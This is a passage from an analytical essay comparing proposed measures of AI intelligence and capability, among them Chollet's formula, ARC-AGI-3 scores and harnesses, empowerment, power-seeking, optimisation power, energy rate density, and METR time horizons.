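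Wang's definition doesn't mention people, and it differs sharply from universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI gets the highest possible score on that measure but falls outside Wang's definition because it needs unlimited computing power. Wang's definition describes a kind of system but doesn't supply a scale, so it can't be used to rank two programs that both meet it.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

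*On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills and proposes a scale for measuring it. Under this definition, a training algorithm that can produce programs for many games is intelligent, while the finished program for one game has skill but no intelligence. Developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules, so the measure discounts both.

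The formula uses the lengths of programs, as Kolmogorov complexity does. Let S be the shortest program that performs a given task well enough. The formula then has four main ingredients:

- The scope is the set of tasks that count. Each task has a threshold of sufficient skill, θ, and a value, ω, for reaching it.
- Priors, P, are the share of the information in S that the system has before training.
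- Experience, E, is the share of the information in S that the system receives during training, counting only what is relevant and new to it at each step.
- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of S that would still be missing if we had both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.

Generalisation difficulty is the least obvious of these. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and then has to classify −0.1, whose correct label is "true". The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both examples, but it gets −0.1 wrong. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the shortest rule that fits the training examples also works on the new cases, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

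The intelligence of a system is then

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

where C stands for each course of training that brings the system up to the threshold on task T, and p_C is the probability of that course. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task for which S is 100 bits long and ωθ is 1, and that both always succeed.

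| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Information at the start | 20 bits | 60 bits |
| Information from practice | 40 bits | 60 bits |
| P + E | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| GD | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.25 |

System A scores twice as high because it reached the same skill level with half as much information. System B lacked only 40 bits at the start but took in 60, because a slow learner may have to receive some information more than once. If A reached the threshold in only half of its possible courses of training, its score would fall to 0.25, the same as B's.

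The ranking also depends on which tasks are in scope and how much each is valued. If A scores 0.1 on a second task and B scores 0.5, B has the higher average, 0.375 against 0.3. If we double the value of the first task, A leads by 0.55 to 0.5. *On the Measure of Intelligence* acknowledges that these values are subjective, so the weights in its formula depend on whoever decides which tasks matter instead of on a reference machine.

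Nobody has computed the full formula for a real system. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, and for most real tasks we don't know the shortest adequate program. We would also need to know the probability of every course of training that could succeed, and how much information a network's initial state contains about the solution. *On the Measure of Intelligence* describes fully quantifying prior knowledge as impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

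*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) introduces a computable substitute called the g-index. Language models wrote small programs from instructions in English, and the researchers scored each program by its similarity to a reference program. They measured generalisation difficulty by the distance between the reference program and the nearest program in the training set, and experience by computing power and training time. GPT2-345M had the highest g-index, with an average performance of 0.697. The larger GPT2-1.5B performed slightly better, at 0.708, but ranked lower because it used twice as many examples and about 46 times as much computing.

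The g-index therefore rewards efficiency, as intended. But these models had all learned from large amounts of text before the experiment, and the researchers gave every model the same constant for priors, so the ranking leaves out most of what the models already knew.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, puts part of his idea into practice in a series of tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the latest, a collection of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player has to work out each game's rules and goal by acting, without instructions, and the later levels combine ideas from the earlier ones.

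The designers limit priors to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the assumptions that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They don't try to measure these priors. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers consider two games too similar if one program that solves both could be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This check doesn't depend on how people perform.

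The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI system took, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level the first time they played the game. The level score is (h/a)², so a system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1 per cent. Systems get some extra credit for beating the baseline, up to a limit, but can't score more than 100 per cent on a game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last a weight of 5/15.

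These choices can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck, while another completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people do. The first scores 6/15, or 40 per cent, and the second scores 25 per cent. If the designers had not squared the ratio, the second would have scored 50 per cent and ranked above the first.

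Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them solved every level. So the claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people solved each one. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The selection also excludes puzzles that almost nobody can solve, so a system that could learn them quickly would get no credit. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts comparisons with human players as useful evidence, but warns against defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency.

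### Results in 2026

When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model could play it. The best score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to figures revised in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two later models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, as reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

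The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. The standard harness is the same for all companies' models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

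OpenAI had already shown in July how much this could matter. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its earliest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one set-up without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

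For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's memory features and its reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW also corrects a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8.

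"GPT-6 Astra" refers to two systems here, a model with its own notes and a model with OpenAI's memory management. The difference matters more in a test of adaptation than in most other tests, because a language model's weights stay fixed while it plays. Whatever it learns about a game has to be in the material it carries from move to move, and if the harness discards some of that material, the model loses some of what it learned. Human players kept their memories, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer basis for comparing Astra with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, although it partly measures how well they take notes.

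Not every harness belongs to the system in this sense. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. Some of the intelligence in the first result came from the people who built the harness. By contrast, OpenAI's memory features worked across nearly all the games in a private set, so they can't be tailored to a particular puzzle.

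With these features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. It calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

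Learning uses other resources besides actions. The test doesn't count reasoning between moves, so a system can reason for any length of time before acting. Astra's run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. So although Astra adapts in fewer actions than people do, it costs far more per game.

The score also ignores what a system learned before its first move. *ARC-AGI-3* says that developers' models had probably already learned from material related to the two previous tests. A Google model, for example, used those tests' numbering of colours although its instructions didn't mention it. The foundation keeps most of the new games private and tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official results, but the score has no term for priors. Astra's result therefore shows only that it needs little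 experience of a new game. Chollet's formula also takes priors into account, and we don't know how much earlier training Astra's speed required.

Measuring how fast systems adapt does not require a human baseline. If one system completes a level in 10 actions and another in 20, the first has adapted faster. Comparing the systems directly would even be more informative at this stage, because two systems that comfortably beat the baseline can both score 100 per cent. However, the games would still be designed by people for people to solve.

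### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should aim for speed of adaptation instead of generality. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the ability to learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. A system's score would be how quickly it learns new skills.

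Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people seem general only because we don't notice what we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, since programs play far better. They also argue that a system with finite energy will do worse if it spreads its learning over infinitely many tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, because a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

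The reply is convincing, but it applies to artificial learners too. If no system can adapt quickly to everything, we have to decide which tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the measure to tasks with "utility" and mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions, but they leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument. But a ranking depends on that choice. If one system learns laboratory tasks in a day and household tasks in a month, and another does the reverse, we can't say which adapts faster overall until we decide how much each kind of task matters.

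Their case for specialisation also doesn't fit their measure well. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of what a specialist can achieve. AlphaFold is excellent at that task, but that isn't evidence of how fast it could learn another one. The argument works better if we rate the process that produces specialists, as Chollet does when he separates the learner from the finished program.

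They reject human baselines for evaluation because focusing on human-level performance could limit tests to tasks that suit people. "Superhuman" is still a comparison with people, but the proposed measure doesn't need that comparison, because a system can learn faster than its predecessor whether or not either learns faster than a person.

### The Survival Game

In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) count failures instead of time. In their Survival Game, a system keeps proposing solutions to a problem until one works, and fewer failures mean higher intelligence. They compare the system to a species that must find a way to survive within a limited number of attempts.

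They distinguish three levels, according to whether the average number of failures and its variance are finite. Whether they are finite depends on how often very long runs of failure occur. Three invented systems illustrate the difference:

| Share of problems with at least n failures | At least 10 failures | At least 1,000 failures | Average | Variance | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | infinite | infinite | Limited |
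| 1/n² | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1.64 | infinite | Capable |
| 1/n³ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1.20 | 0.64 | Autonomous |

The second system needs few attempts on average, but in rare cases it needs so many that the variance is infinite. Only a system at the Autonomous level finds solutions reliably. Zhan and colleagues found that AI systems reached this level on simple tasks but were far from it in vision, search, recommendation and language. They projected from the way results improved with model size that a system would need about 10²⁶ parameters to be autonomous on general tasks. They estimated that hardware would take 70 years to support such a model, even if chips kept improving at their historical rate.

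Both the levels and the projection go well beyond what anyone can observe. Every finite test gives a finite average, so placing a system at the Limited level means fitting a curve to its failures and assuming that the curve continues. The projection extends far past the size of any existing model and assumes that greater size is what will reduce failures. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled without any change to its parameters. Those games differ from the tasks in the Survival Game, so this doesn't refute the projection, but it shows that a system can come to need fewer attempts without getting larger.

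The count of failures doesn't refer to human performance. But search, recommendation and language are tasks people want done, and people usually decide which answers are right.

### The source of new problems

Animals face problems that nobody set, such as a drought or a new predator, and an animal that fails to cope dies. For an AI system, someone usually has to supply both the problem and a way to tell whether it has been solved. ARC-AGI-3 lets the player work out the goal, but the designers have already written the winning condition into the game. A system that ignored the goal and taught itself to make symmetrical patterns would score zero, however quickly it learned.

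Whether a problem is new also depends on the system. A maze is not new to a program that has practised on a million generated mazes. The terms for priors and generalisation difficulty in Chollet's formula would correct for this if anyone could calculate them. In practice, test designers keep their problems secret and hope that no system has been trained on anything too similar.

A random generator like the one in the Algorithmic IQ test could produce the problems instead of human designers. Researchers could then measure how fast agents learn without needing human-made puzzles or human players. But the agents' ranking would depend on which problems the generator produces most often, and someone has to choose the generator.

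## Can control, information or energy be the measure?

Some proposed measures don't use problems, so they don't require choosing a problem generator. They measure how much an agent can control, how improbable its results are, or how much energy flows through it. A researcher could apparently calculate any of these without knowing what the system is for.

### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to show that options can be worth having before we know what we will use them for. Polani, Alexander Klyubin and Chrystopher Nehaniv had proposed a measure of such options in 2005. They defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its later observations:

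$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here A is an action or sequence of actions, S is what the agent observes afterwards, and I(A;S) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S. The formula uses the action probabilities that make this number largest.

If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. In the first demonstration, an agent in a maze could move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay still, and it observed only its location. In open space it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, leaving three cells, or about 1.58 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 cells from open space (3.70 bits) and six from a corner (2.58 bits). Uncertainty about results lowers empowerment. If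 an agent has two actions and each produces the other's result one time in ten, it has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

Empowerment is attractive as a measure because the same formula covers very different agents. Salge and colleagues mention money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. An agent with zero empowerment can't affect anything it perceives, which they treat as equivalent to death. They also hypothesize that evolution increases the empowerment of organisms. If it does, we could compare a digital organism with its descendants and ask whether a new sensor had made the descendants more empowered.

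Empowerment measures what an agent's body and surroundings allow it to do, not what it does. If a chess champion and a coin-flipping program take turns controlling the same robot, both have the same empowerment, because the formula uses the best choice of actions in either case.

Empowerment also counts outcomes without regard to their importance. A program that can switch 1,000 lamps on and off and see the result has 1,000 bits of empowerment, while one that can only release or withhold a vaccine has one bit. Ignoring the lamps would require us to decide what matters. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds this decision into the mathematics as a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly defines empowerment only for a fixed starting state, number of steps and output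 variable. Evolution gave animals their sensors, but people choose them for AI systems, and the choice can reverse a ranking. If one agent can reach five rows of a grid but only one column, and another can reach four columns but only one row, the first ranks higher if the sensor reports rows, and the second if it reports columns.

### The empowerment of language models

Calculating channel capacity takes a great deal of computation, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), so researchers usually approximate it. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner estimated a related quantity for language models, which they called "effective empowerment". It is the average amount of information that an agent's actual actions carry about later states, with nearer states counting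 for more. Unlike channel capacity, it depends on how the agent behaves.

Their method trains neural networks to predict later observations from the current one, with and without the action as an input. The more the action helps, the higher the estimate of empowerment. They tested it on text versions of two puzzles, using GPT-4o-mini to move around a small grid and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three rods. In the grid, the model had little empowerment when fixed boxes confined it to two squares, more when it had an open route, and more still when it could push the boxes. The correlation between the estimates and directly calculated values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Song and colleagues then applied the method to web browsing and the use of software tools, and report that empowerment correlated strongly with average task performance.

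This is the best evidence that a measure of control can track the capability of AI systems, though the models in the two puzzles date from 2024. The theory behind it assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, but in most real work only a few states are worth reaching. Suppose an agent comes to a fork and always takes the left exit, which is the only one worth taking. Its effective empowerment there is zero because its choice is completely predictable, while an agent that chooses between the two exits by tossing a coin gets one bit.

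Song and colleagues avoided this problem in the grid by asking the model to reach randomly chosen squares, which made its actions vary. Their estimator is not given the goals, but the goals still affect the behaviour it measures. If every prompt had named the same square, a model that always took the same route would have scored zero.

### Power over many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures options by how useful they are. Roughly, the power of a state is the best reward an agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. For example, an agent might be able to move permanently to any one of n end states, each with a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. On average the best of them is worth

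$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

so a state with one option has a power of 1/2, a state with two has 2/3 and a state with three has 3/4. This fits the ordinary idea that money is a form of power because it is useful for so many purposes.

The average depends on which reward functions are likely. If only end state A ever carries a reward of 1, a state that leads only to A has a power of 1, and a state that offers a choice of B, C and D has a power of 0. Turner and colleagues deal with this by shuffling the rewards among the states. When the reward is placed at each of the four end states in turn, the state with three options does better in three cases out of four. This is a good reason to expect options to be useful when we know nothing about the goal, but it gives the four cases equal weight, which is itself a distribution over goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges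 that what the best policies tend to do "seems to depend on one's prior beliefs". Power needs weights for goals even within one environment, much as universal intelligence needs weights for environments.

The result also depends on how we divide the world into states. If we split A into 1,000 states that differ only in the position of a pebble, and give each its own random reward, the state that led only to A now has far more power than the state we compared it with.

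Power describes an agent's situation rather than the agent itself, because it assumes that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues also define a version for agents that don't, which could in principle rank AI systems. Song and colleagues recorded something close to this version in the grid when they averaged a model's success over randomly chosen goals. That average reflects only the model's skill at reaching squares in a small grid.

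### Optimisation power

*Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, looks at results instead of options. If an agent achieves outcome x, its optimisation power in bits is

$$-\log_2\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as preferred as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

The eight-tile sliding puzzle that Menezes used has 181,440 arrangements reachable by legal moves. Only one is the solution, so a program that solves the puzzle exerts log₂ 181,440, or about 17.5 bits.

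Optimisation power applies to a chess move, a car or a wing, whether a mind or natural selection produced it. It also avoids a bias in how people judge machines, because its baseline is a random outcome rather than what people find easy. Yudkowsky thinks that people give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee would find them very hard. They can therefore conclude that AI has made no progress because it still fails at things that take them no effort.

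Measuring optimization in bits requires a preference ordering, as Yudkowsky says explicitly. If we only want the first tile in the top left corner, one arrangement in nine is good enough, and the solved puzzle is worth only 3.2 bits. The calculation also requires a measure over outcomes. If shuffling leaves half of the puzzles solved, a solved puzzle is worth one bit.

We could try to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, but we would need a rule for when to attribute preferences at all. If thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, we can always imagine a mind that wanted exactly that sequence and exerted 30 bits of optimization to get it. Yudkowsky proposes that we attribute a goal to something only if this shortens our description of what happens. Describing the sequence as a goal takes about 30 bits, the same as recording the flips, so the rule excludes the imaginary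 mind. But two real agents with different goals still have different preference orderings, and a bit of one agent's success need not be worth a bit of the other's.

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, readers proposed several counterexamples. One described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads. It can't score more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then encloses a star to power its search for evidence that the coin is really gone. Another reader compared two tasks that each involve producing ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits have to make a pleasant song. Many more sequences qualify, so success scores less, although this task is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of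 code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who guessed at random and couldn't see the rule. He is right, but no useful AI system searches that way, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much skill a task takes.

The score also leaves out time and computation. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* considered using bits per second, but noted that this would rise with clock speed, and that a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent when it runs a billion times faster. Yudkowsky reserves "intelligence" for efficient optimisation across many domains, so someone would have to choose the domains. He also accepts that we can't calculate exact figures for most real problems, and a participant in *How to measure optimisation power* considers his measure "of little practical use". The measure would be easy to calculate for an AI system that solves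 sliding puzzles, but for a chatbot that gives medical advice, we would have to know what share of all possible answers are at least as good as the one it gave.

### Functional information

Hazen and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, proposed a similar measure for molecules, organisms and other complex systems, building on work by the biologist Jack Szostak. The functional information of a system is

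$$I(E_x) = -\log_2 F(E_x)$$

where F(Eₓ) is the share of all possible configurations that perform a given function at least as well as level Eₓ. RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, uses an alphabet of four letters, so a strand of ten letters has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If 1,024 of them bind to a certain target at least weakly, weak binding requires 10 bits. If only four bind strongly, strong binding requires 18.

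This measures complexity better than the amount of genetic information does, because useless letters add nothing. But someone has to specify the function. The four sequences that bind strongly to one target might bind to another no better than half of all sequences do, so they would have 18 bits for the first function and one bit for the second. Carnegie Science's *Complexity*, a page about this research, acknowledges that complexity has meaning only "in the context of 'function'".

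The same formula could apply to a neural network, with its possible weight settings as the configurations. But it would not distinguish a network that answers every true-or-false question in a set correctly from one that gets every answer wrong. Reversing the sign of a network's final output turns each right answer into a wrong one, so each setting that is always right has a counterpart that is always wrong. Both functions therefore require the same number of bits, and the first network is better only because we want correct answers.

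In 2023 Michael Wong, Hazen and colleagues proposed that functional information increases in any system in which many configurations undergo selection for some function. Persistence might be a function that nobody has to choose, but selection can favour things that aren't valuable, as Sen's example of the slaves shows. Hazen's group has also experimented with Avida, a platform for evolving small computer programs. Functional information is much harder to measure in large language models, because weights that work are far too rare to find by random sampling.

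### Energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson objects that information is too hard to define and measure. *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (Chaisson, 2010) proposes using energy instead. A system's energy rate density is the energy that flows through it per second, divided by its mass. The Sun emits about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is about 2 ergs per second per gram, or 0.0002 watts per kilogram. The other figures in the table, converted to watts per kilogram, come from *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (Chaisson, 2014).

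| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Animals | 0.3 to 10 |
| Human brain while thinking | nearly 100 |
| Early industrial engines | 10 |
| Modern industrial society | 300 |
| Jet aircraft | 3,000 |

The figure for the brain looks too high, since the usual estimate of 20 watts for a brain of 1.4 kilograms gives about 14 watts per kilogram. Still, the measure's ranking of the main groups broadly matches the order in which they appeared. It also puts galaxies, animals and machines on one scale and uses only physical quantities. Chaisson contrasts it with the number of genes, by which an apple (57,000) outranks a human (22,300).

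But it also gives strange rankings. *What can we learn from a master plot of energy rate versus mass* (van Duin, 2024) collects figures for a much wider range of systems. A 20-year-old man uses 2.2 watts per kilogram on average, less than a newborn baby, who uses 3.1. *E. coli* bacteria reach 5,800 when they grow fastest, which puts them above jet aircraft in Chaisson's table. Nuclear bombs reach at least 10¹⁸, although van Duin excludes them as unstable.

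For machines, the most serious problem is that waste raises the score. An old-fashioned bulb that weighs 50 grams and uses 60 watts has an energy rate density of 1,200 watts per kilogram. An LED lamp of the same weight that gives the same light for 9 watts has only 180, though it is the more sophisticated device. Similarly, suppose two programs play identical chess on identical 2-kilogram laptops, but one does pointless calculations that make its laptop draw 30 watts instead of 15. Its score doubles from 7.5 to 15 watts per kilogram. Measures such as "intelligence per watt" rightly count energy use against a system.

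Chaisson thinks that each kind of system has an optimum range of energy, between too little to sustain it and enough to destroy it, so he doesn't claim that more is always better. That range explains why bombs don't last, but both lamps work fine within their limits.

The score also depends on what is counted as part of the system. Chaisson divides a society's energy use by the mass of its people and finds that the result has risen over a long period. Van Duin also counts the mass of buildings and everything else people have made, and finds a fall from 0.043 watts per kilogram in 1900 to 0.017 today. For an Intel Core i7 processor, he gets about 26,000 watts per kilogram for the whole component and 610,000 for the chip inside it.

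Such figures describe hardware, and it isn't clear how they would apply to an AI model, which has no mass of its own and can run on many different machines. If we count the equipment that runs the model, we have to decide how much to include. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a data centre with one type of Nvidia server needs 2.44 times as much power as its graphics processors alone. Including the rest of the data centre also adds mass.

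### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify civilisations by their total energy use, which removes the problem of mass. As van Duin describes the scale, a type 1 civilisation can use all the energy available on its planet, about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ watts for the sunlight that reaches Earth. Type 2 uses the whole output of its star, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in the case of the Sun, and type 3 uses that of its galaxy, 6.3 × 10³⁶ watts for the Milky Way. Astronomers often use Carl Sagan's formula for the values in between:

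$$K = \frac{\log_{10} P - 6}{10}$$

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which gives 0.73. The scale suits astronomy, because an observer could in principle estimate a distant civilisation's energy use without knowing anything about what it values.

Some writers have treated growth in energy use as progress in its own right. The anthropologist Leslie White argued in the 1940s that culture advances as people harness more energy per head or use it more efficiently. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that emerged in 2022, leaves out efficiency and makes it a goal for civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. Some supporters argue that physical processes tend to produce systems that capture more energy. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that we should want such systems, just as it doesn't follow that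 we should want whatever natural selection favours.

A civilisation with more energy can usually do more, but the scale counts the energy used, not what people get from it. If the world doubled its consumption by replacing every efficient machine with a wasteful one, its score would rise from 0.73 to 0.76. The score would fall to 0.70 if an AI system found a way to do everything the world does now with half the energy. Van Duin suggests that AI could make society more complex through better information processing, without a higher energy rate density.

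## How far do the scales now in use depend on humans?

The scales that developers and forecasters follow most closely in 2026 are based on test results, not on control or energy. METR's time horizon rates a model by how long skilled people take to do the tasks it can complete, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and demand scales rate what each task requires. Two other measures track how well a model predicts text and how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Each of these can depend on humans by using human performance as the baseline, taking its tasks from people, or relying on human values to determine what counts as success.

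| Measure | Human baseline | Source of the tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Working time of skilled people | Software and research work | Passing checks that people wrote |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None | Existing benchmarks | Each benchmark's marking scheme |
| Demand scales | None measured | Existing benchmarks | Each benchmark's marking scheme |
| Prediction loss | None | Text, mostly by people | Predicting what the writer wrote next |
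| Computing power for fixed performance | None needed | Any chosen test | Reaching a chosen score |

### Human working time as a unit

The time horizon is the scale that depends most openly on people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it to express what AI systems can do "in terms of human capabilities". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task.

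An AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes people time t:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of success on a one-hour task, 50 per cent on a four-hour task and 20 per cent on a 16-hour task. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times less.

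In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and few of its tasks were long enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of their 20 November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a press report that puts the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, doubling every 3.6 months. That figure is second-hand and has no margin of error, so "at least 16 hours" is still the more reliable figure.

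Human completion times, the unit of measurement, are also less certain for longer tasks. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail. METR already relied on expert estimates for tasks without reliable human times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones.

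The trend in METR's time horizons depends less on the people METR hires than the individual horizons do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. That is because hiring people who took twice as long on every task would double every model's horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged.

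This protection fails if the error differs between short and long tasks. Suppose the horizon rises from one hour to 16 in 16 months, which is one doubling every four months. If the people who timed the long tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the short ones, the short-task group would have needed 32 hours for the long tasks. By that group's times, the horizon would have doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

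The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI systems. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

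### Scales inferred from passes and failures

To compare human time with difficulty for AI, Fithian needed a way to estimate difficulty from the AI systems' own results. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, provides one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the methods of psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, did not apply to AI progress, but researchers now use them widely for this purpose. They infer a latent scale, which places systems by ability and tasks by difficulty, from the record of which systems pass which tasks. The chance that system i passes task j is

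$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - d_j)}}$$

where θ is the system's ability, d is the task's difficulty and a is the slope, or how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. If the slope is 1 and the system's ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, the chance is 73 per cent. The formula has the same shape as the one for Elo ratings, with a task in place of the opponent. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted results match the observed ones as closely as possible.

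Two systems don't have to take all the same tests to be compared. If one took tests 1 and 2 and the other took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 link them. Such links allow comparisons between models that are years apart, even though the early ones would fail every current test and the recent ones would pass every old one. Genewein and colleagues regard this "benchmark stitching" as a sound basis for extrapolating capabilities.

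The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method to whole benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. These are the scores of some leading OpenAI models, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*:

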